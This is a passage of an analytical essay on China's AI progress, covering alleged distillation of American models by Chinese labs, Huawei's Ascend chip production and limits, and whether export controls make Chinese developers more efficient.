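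The 32-billion-parameter student fell further behind R1 on tests that DeepSeek did not highlight. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, it scored 31.3% at following instructions in eight languages, compared with R1's 67.7%. On AIME 2025, whose problems came out after R1's release, the student scored 49.6% and R1 70.0%. The student's score was 23 points lower than on the 2024 problems, while R1's was about 10 points lower, so part of what the student had learned seems to have been specific to familiar kinds of problem.

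Estimates that cover a broad range of abilities are therefore more useful, but there are few of them. The research institute Ai2 used distillation in making Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports results close to those of the Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on roughly a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound, because distillation was only one part of Ai2's method. (Epoch AI also describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, whereas Ai2 itself claims only to have narrowed the gap to them.)

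OpenAI's "mini" models are a second piece of evidence. Judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse, though, on questions that require recalling many facts.

From this evidence, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it, though it called this a weak guess. A threefold reduction in the compute needed would shrink the follower's gap from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, and even Olmo 3's upper bound of sixfold would leave a gap of about 1.7-fold.

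One reason to doubt a larger effect is that a student model can only be so much smaller than its teacher. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same breadth of ability. Another reason is that a model normally has to learn from its own trial and error to reason across many kinds of task, such as operating software or carrying out long programming jobs. A follower has to build the practice environments and pay for that reinforcement learning itself. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going further may still take larger-scale reinforcement learning.

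Distillation also can't teach a student model what the teacher model refuses to answer. Kimi K3 trails the leading American models much further at exploiting software flaws than in general ability, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples. This explanation fits the test results, but so would a lack of training on such tasks.

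### The accusations

American companies suspected distillation before R1 appeared. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After R1's release, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published evidence of organised distillation campaigns in February 2026.

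Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most specific account. It accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column of the table below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI used for MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
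|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | 130 billion |

Claude is not available commercially in China, so the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

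The three cases differ greatly in scale. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would amount to less than half the text it used to distill R1 into Qwen, and about 0.01% of V3's training text. Given those numbers, Claude's answers can't have been the main source of DeepSeek's progress, though DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more heavily. MiniMax's total is over thirty times the size of the R1 distillation text and could have made a real difference to its models.

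On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu), bringing the total to six companies, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and said it went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

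The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of these, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the alleged distillation period had ended. The models released after R1 could have helped DeepSeek train later versions of V3 and R1, but not the original versions that caused the shock.

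The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, weeks before K3 appeared. That was too late for most of K3's main training run, but Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in post-training, where a few billion tokens have a large effect.

### The replies

DeepSeek had addressed the question in *DeepSeek-R1*, which stated that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally added such text in the last phase of pre-training. It also said it made R1's first reasoning examples from thousands of R1-Zero's answers, which V3 and human annotators tidied up. That account is consistent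 with R1-Zero's results, but outsiders cannot check the data.

Some analysts compare the words each model uses unusually often and infer from the similarities which models learned from which. Epoch AI reports that this method suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch gives the finding little weight, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

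None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the agencies' advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu that Reuters later uncovered. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

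Distillation is a standard technique, as the Chinese officials said. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading companies routinely distill their own models. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict training competing models on their outputs. The clearest violations are therefore breach of contract and the use of fake accounts. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that the American companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over the works they trained on.

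Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

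The second view fits the technical evidence better. A stronger model's outputs don't contain instructions for building latent attention or keeping 2,048 chips busy, and V3's low training compute came mainly from its small number of active parameters. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, distillation alone also couldn't cover a tenfold gap. But a several-fold saving would still be as large as the 2.5-fold gain Moonshot reports for all of K3's new training methods combined.

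### Restrictions on outputs

Since February 2026 Anthropic has introduced software that looks for signs of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts. It has tightened checks on the education, research and startup accounts that resellers often abused, and it shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House promised in April to share intelligence with American companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that abilities gained by distillation might not last as detection improved.

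In their advisory, the agencies also recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to users they suspect of distillation. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

If the agencies are right, the restrictions have not stopped the practice so far. The alleged use of Fable 5 for K3 came months after Anthropic announced its countermeasures, and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, according to the advisory. A company that sells answers to millions of customers cannot easily refuse them to a rival who buys through many accounts. It could offer its best model only to selected customers, so that rivals would have to train on the outputs of an older or weaker model, but it would lose revenue.

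### Why distillation helps a follower catch up but not lead

A student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would be as good as the teacher. In practice it is usually somewhat worse, and it comes later because the follower cannot collect answers until the leader's model is available. A follower could do better than any one teacher on some tests by combining several, and the agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model. To pass the frontier more generally, though, a follower needs something the teachers lack, such as a new method or more reinforcement learning. Distillation can help with that indirectly, since compute saved on catching up can go to experiments.

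Chip controls do not cover the transfer of a stronger model's outputs. The leader's chips generate the answers, and the follower receives them as text. The 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distill R1 would fit on a memory stick.

Anthropic is only partly right to argue that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. Sending questions to the stronger model takes almost no compute, and training a model with as many active parameters as V3 on MiniMax's estimated 130 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of V3's total. Advanced chips matter for training the base model before distillation and for reinforcement learning afterward, and a shortage of chips still limits both.

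## Whether a breakthrough can come from hardware

China could also ease its shortage of compute by making its own chips. Its leading chip designer is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. A hardware breakthrough would have to close much of that gap quickly to cause a shock like that of R1 or K3.

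### What a better chip requires

DeepSeek could try each of V3's new methods on chips it already had, but a better chip depends on new physical products from several companies and can't be finished until the last of those products is ready.

A chip's designer first lays out the circuits, which usually takes two years or more. A foundry then prints them in dozens of layers on silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. The foundry's process determines how small the transistors can be, and a new process takes years to develop. Another factory packages the dies with memory. Developers also need software that turns their programs into efficient instructions for the chip. Nvidia has been improving its software, CUDA, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind.

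Yield, the share of dies that work, takes time to improve because engineers have to find and remove the causes of defects one by one. If defects fall at random with density D per square millimetre, the yield of a die with area A is:

Y = e^(−DA)

Defects lower the yield of large dies most. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C (about 665 square millimetres each) and 35% for those in the newer Ascend 950 (about 400). A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would produce around 60 working dies for the 950, compared with 19 for the 910C. The 70% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why Huawei would choose smaller dies for its new chip, even though they have less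 room for circuits.

Outsiders can follow most of this work. Huawei has announced its chips years in advance. At its September 2026 conference, it brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by nine months, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The company also admitted there that supply could not keep up with demand.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and other public evidence that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

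### The Ascend 910C and CloudMatrix

The 910C was Huawei's best AI chip in 2025. Its rated speed with 16-bit numbers is about 780 trillion FLOP per second, 79% of an H100's. DeepSeek's researchers found that in practice it performed 60% as well as an H100, according to CFR.

It also depended on components from outside mainland China. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found dies from TSMC in Taiwan and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the US restricted them.

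Huawei compensates for slower chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one machine across 16 racks, which are connected by optical cables. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 faster chips in one rack. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's system has five times as many chips, each a third as fast. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) that CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's system.

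| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Total 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | About 300 | About 180 |
| Link speed per chip (gigabytes per second) | 400 | 900 |
| Power (kilowatts) | About 550 | About 145 |
| Speed per kilowatt (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | 0.5 | 1.2 |

CloudMatrix is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's machine but needs 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use raises costs but doesn't stop China from running the machines. The supply of chips is a harder limit, because China has few and each CloudMatrix takes 384. Joining chips this way makes better use of them but doesn't increase their total speed.

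Huawei's next system, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 of the new Ascend 950s. On paper, a full system is equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, twice the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. In CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. In the larger system, traffic between distant chips has to share links, so full speed isn't guaranteed. Performance will depend on how well software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well this works.

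### The Ascend 950

The 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's prompt. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic. The 950DT has faster memory for decoding, the stage in which the model generates its answer one token at a time.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 12,500 | About 8,000 | About 8,000 | About 54,000 |
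| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 128 | 96 or 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |

(The B300's TPP is calculated from Epoch AI's figure for its speed, so it is slightly below the earlier estimate of about 56,000.) By TPP, Huawei's new 950 is about a third slower than the older 910C. Its dies, which Huawei now depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC to make, are smaller and hold less circuitry. But the 950 can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the 910C does not support in the form that DeepSeek trains with, and its links are 2.5 times as fast.

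The gap with Nvidia also depends on the task. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 system delivers about three times as much inference per chip as the 950DT, with roughly equal energy use per token. It puts the GB300's advantage at eight to ten times for training, which needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's. That ratio is fair for inference but much too favourable to Huawei for training.

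Even these comparisons assume that the chips meet their specification. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (SemiAnalysis) that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks do. Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker stacks with weaker dies, whereas Nvidia sorts only its processors. The 950 therefore comes in many variants with different numbers of working cores. The one they tested had 28 cores for matrix multiplication.

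### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Adjusted for speed, the 2026 figures are equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI made the 2026 estimate by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory can support.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
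|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

HBM is the tightest limit, since SMIC could make far more dies than Huawei has memory for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At the yield in the example above, a third of those wafers would provide enough working dies for about 600,000 Ascend 950s a month.

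HBM is hard to make because a manufacturer has to stack eight or more memory dies, connect them vertically and keep nearly every connection free of faults. CXMT, China's largest memory company, is only beginning to make it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as of 25 November 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high. Huawei ships HBM under its own brand but names no supplier, so outsiders can't tell where it comes from.

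CXMT plans to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, still only about 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and combines each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028, the gap would be 100-fold and would depend less on HBM supply, with Nvidia having about 11 times as much usable HBM and about 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers would raise its 2028 output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

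A software advance could loosen this limit. Methods such as DeepSeek's compressed attention make cheap, slow memory more useful. But Nvidia is also short of high-bandwidth memory, and its customers can use the same methods.

The second limit is the size of the transistors. The most advanced factories print them with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres allows very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and can be misaligned, which raises costs and lowers yields.

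SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead until at least 2030. SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20%. Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. Most of that gain has to come from larger dies and more dies in each package, both of which lower yields. The 970 would be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024.

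### Running and refining models on Ascend chips

DeepSeek already runs much of its service on Huawei's chips. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company released the software behind its V4.1 Flash service on 1 December, along with figures from two hours of live operation. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, and half of the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first word of an answer. Revenue per chip was about ¥118 an hour (roughly $17), far above the $2 hourly rental price that DeepSeek assumed for an H800.

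This followed a larger release on 30 September, in which DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its main low-level software, including the programs for matrix multiplication, latent attention and sending tokens between experts. The release also included support for TileLang, a language for writing such programs. Shan and Patel describe the arrangement as an exchange, since Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy enough compute for its models. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek also helps design future chips.

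Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI rates it much lower. Both could be right, because DeepSeek's engineers have tuned the software for DeepSeek's own models, and a developer with an unusual design would have to do similar work of its own.

In June 2026, a team from Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to a Shenzhen government announcement reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The team adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters instead of a small subset, so the chips had to hold and exchange updates for the whole model. This was a serious test of memory and communication, but a thousand chips is a small cluster, and post-training usually takes far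 less compute than pre-training. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is also generating answers, which suits Ascend chips relatively well.

### Models pre-trained on Chinese chips

DeepSeek has had trouble using Huawei's Ascend chips for the most demanding stage of model development. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train a model called R2 on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. Cunningham finds no evidence that this included pre-training.

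V5 may be different, because DeepSeek plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese press report that TechNode relayed in *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

Other Chinese companies have already pre-trained large models without Nvidia chips. On 30 June 2026 Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model to complete full training on Chinese-made chips, of which Meituan used more than 50,000. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says the run covered over 35 trillion tokens and never had to go back to an earlier saved version.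 By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3 and about as much as V4-Pro.

Meituan has not named the chip, but it said its accelerators had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore rules out the 910C and suggests the older 910B, which has 64. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that many people infer a 910C instead, partly from evidence of 64 gigabytes per die. The 910C has two dies, so it would fit Meituan's description if Meituan counted each die as one accelerator. The cluster would then contain only about 25,000 chips. Either way, the memory probably came from abroad, since Chinese companies were not yet making high-bandwidth memory in quantity. LongCat shows that Chinese chip designs can support a large training run, but it doesn't show that China can already make all the parts.

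In Meituan's own tests, LongCat scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham reports that it does worse in outside tests, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

In a second case, China Telecom's AI laboratory reports in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) that it pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and trained a smaller one, with 29 billion, entirely on Ascend. The 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at the other operations that every layer needs, so the engineers chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. This made training about 10% faster.

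These runs have made outdated the argument in Epoch AI's 2025 article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese chips were too scattered and too prone to defects for frontier-scale training. The remaining problem is getting enough chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a pre-training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, though delays could stretch it to 146, while the same number of GB300s would take around five. The Ascend cluster would use about a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026. The developer would also need several times as much compute for experiments as for the run itself.

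### China's work on EUV machines

A Chinese EUV machine would remove SMIC's main handicap. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

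Going from a prototype to mass production also takes a long time. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019. A follower can go faster because it knows the method works and can copy parts of it, as with algorithms. But it still has to reproduce extremely smooth mirrors and a light source that runs day and night. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be useful to SMIC until after 2030.

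Huawei's other plan, a technique called LogicFolding, avoids EUV by stacking two layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. The first phone chip with it, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. Export controls cover few of the tools for joining the layers. But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, and die size is again the problem. If a factory joined untested dies with the yields in the example above, half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks with 800-square-millimetre dies would.

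### Optical and analog chips

Some researchers want to replace digital arithmetic for AI. An optical chip represents numbers by the strength of light beams and multiplies them by dimming the beams. Its parts are much larger than modern transistors, so an older factory can make them without EUV. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), engineers at the American company Lightmatter ran standard language and image models on such a processor at close to digital accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. An H100 is 15 times as fast and uses 700 watts, so it also does more work per watt.

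Lightmatter's chip ran models that had already been trained. A group at Tsinghua University reported in *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (2024) that it had trained optical networks with millions of parameters, far fewer than V3's 671 billion. An optical processor also has to convert every result back into an electronic signal, and it still has to fetch the parameters from ordinary memory, so it would not relieve China's shortage of HBM.

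Analog electronic chips could, in principle. They store each parameter as the electrical conductance G of a memory cell. Applying voltages V to a column of cells produces a current I that is already the sum of the products:

I = Σ GV

In an analog AI chip, the parameters never leave the memory. IBM's *An analog-AI chip for speech recognition and transcription* (2023) describes a speech model with 45 million parameters on five chips. At that density, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 75,000 chips. Training on these chips is harder than inference because it changes every parameter at every step, and the memory cells are hard to set precisely and wear out.

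Analog computing has become more precise. Peking University researchers reported in 2025 that an analog circuit had solved matrix equations to 24 bits, as precisely as a digital processor. Their matrices measured 16 by 16, while those in large language models have thousands of rows and columns. The researchers projected a thousandfold gain in speed over digital chips, but a projection from such a small circuit is weak evidence of how the technology would perform in training a large model. Neither technology is close to replacing an Ascend or the more powerful B300.

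### Training with little communication

Another approach is to use weak or scattered chips more effectively. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their adjustments after every step, so they need fast links and usually sit in one building. *DiLoCo* (2023), from Google DeepMind, showed that they can talk much less often. Several groups of chips start with the same parameters θ, and each trains its own copy for about 500 steps on different text. The software then averages the copies and moves the shared parameters towards that average:

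Δ = θ − average of the groups' parameters

θ(new) = θ − η × Δ

The number η sets the size of the move (the actual method also adds momentum from earlier moves). With eight groups, the method did as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The models had at most 400 million parameters.

Developers have since used related methods on much larger models. In November 2024, the American startup Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s across three continents. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The training took around 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of V3's total and about a fiftieth of Cunningham's estimate for K3.

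These methods reduce communication but not arithmetic, so they can't create compute that China lacks, but they could make fragmented compute more useful. Chinese companies own chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and several others, and Cunningham points out that developers cannot simply join these into one tightly synchronised cluster. Connecting separate groups of chips loosely would be easier, although each group must be large enough to hold the whole model.

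They also matter for the US rule of November 2026. Ten data centres, each just below the rule's limit of about 760 H100s, could together complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run from the first section's example in under a month. The rule would count them as one if they worked as a single system, but sites that exchange data only occasionally are harder to recognise than one large cluster.

### How hardware and software shocks differ

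| | Software gain | Hardware gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can spread in weeks, or with the next training run | Usually takes years from design to mass production |
| Warning | Often none before a paper or a release | Published plans, factories, data centres |
| Copying | Rivals can use the paper and the code | Rivals need their own designs, factories and suppliers |
| Exposure to controls | Indirect, through the compute for experiments | Direct, through equipment, memory and foreign foundries |

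Hardware advances can still surprise outsiders. The Shenzhen prototype stayed out of the news for most of a year, and Huawei placed orders with TSMC through another company to hide its involvement. Such secrecy hides a company's progress but doesn't shorten the remaining work. Even after an EUV prototype is finished, other governments have years to notice the factories being built and tighten their controls.

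A hardware gain would narrow the compute gap for longer than a published algorithm does, because competitors could not copy it as easily. American companies could adopt DeepSeek's published methods and restore their lead, but more Ascend chips would add compute only for those who can buy them. A hardware gain would also be harder to reverse with export controls once China made all the parts itself.

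The most plausible sudden gain would come from better software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which would speed up every Ascend already in a data centre without requiring a new factory. Huawei has reported a utilization of about 30% in a large training run. Raising this to 50% would multiply effective compute by about 1.7, and it could happen within months of a release like DeepSeek's in September. With a 25-fold difference in production, Huawei's annual output would still provide only about a fifteenth of the effective compute of Nvidia's, even if Nvidia's utilization did not improve.

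## Whether a shortage of chips makes developers more efficient

DeepSeek works on Huawei's software partly because it cannot buy enough Nvidia chips. Some critics of the export controls believe cases like this show that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to find more efficient methods and build up domestic suppliers, and that the controls therefore end up strengthening the industry they target.

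Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known of these critics. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and the government support to develop faster. Huang has a commercial interest, and a column in the Taipei Times (2025) suggested that his main concern was keeping Nvidia in China and stopping customers there from switching to Huawei.

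People who don't sell chips make the same argument. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* makes it most strongly, arguing that without the controls, Chinese companies might have followed the American path of heavy spending. Instead, it says, they learned to get more out of weaker hardware, and their cheap models spread quickly through Chinese businesses, schools and government offices, creating a market for Chinese chips. Business people and investors at Davos also largely agreed that limited compute had made Chinese companies focus on efficiency from the start, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

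John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an idea economists call induced innovation.

### What would have to be true

Chinese developers have become more efficient since 2022, but so has the whole field. The shortage made them more efficient only if it led them to methods they would have found later, or not at all, with more chips.

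For the controls to backfire, the extra efficiency must also more than make up for the compute they withhold. Rhodium's projections imply that strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40% less compute in 2027. To make up for that, they would need methods 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have had. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, that gain equals about six months of extra progress. A 70% cut, Rhodium's worst case for China in 2030, would require methods 3.3 times as efficient, or about 14 months of extra progress. Gaining on American companies would be even harder, because they can adopt any method that a Chinese company publishes.

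The opposing argument is that developers need compute to discover efficient methods, since experiments and other exploratory work take up most of their research compute. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that American companies have a significant edge because they can run far more experiments. If so, a shortage of chips slows the search for efficient methods that could make up for it.

### What Liang Wenfeng has said

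Both sides cite Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. In a May 2023 interview (Yu 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*), he said that copying known methods was cheap, but that research required more compute because it involved many experiments and comparisons. He added that after small experiments, researchers always want to run larger ones. His hedge fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, the year before the controls began. RAND suggests that this early supply may explain DeepSeek's efficiency, which would mean that having plenty of chips, rather than a shortage, made the company efficient.

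In July 2024 Liang told the same Chinese publication, in an interview translated by ChinaTalk, that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more ability out of limited resources, which fits the idea of induced innovation. But by his account, latent attention began when a young researcher looked at how attention methods were evolving and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work.

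Liang also estimated in that interview that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to data. He gave this estimate 21 months after the first controls, so if the shortage was making Chinese developers unusually efficient, the effect had not yet appeared.

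Liang's most quotable remarks come from a meeting with investors in May 2026, and their authenticity is uncertain. In a leaked transcript, part of which Momentum Works translated, he says that American companies have not learned to keep costs down because they don't have to. He also says that exploratory research takes very few chips and mainly needs ideas. But in the minutes that Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributes every difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power.

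Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests that at least some of the comments are genuine. Liang was asking investors for money at the time, so he had reason to stress both DeepSeek's thrift and its need for chips.

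The remarks are easier to reconcile if researchers need few chips to come up with an idea but many to test it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports from the minutes that DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available. Latent attention began as one researcher's idea, so a severe shortage could prevent DeepSeek's next invention of that kind.

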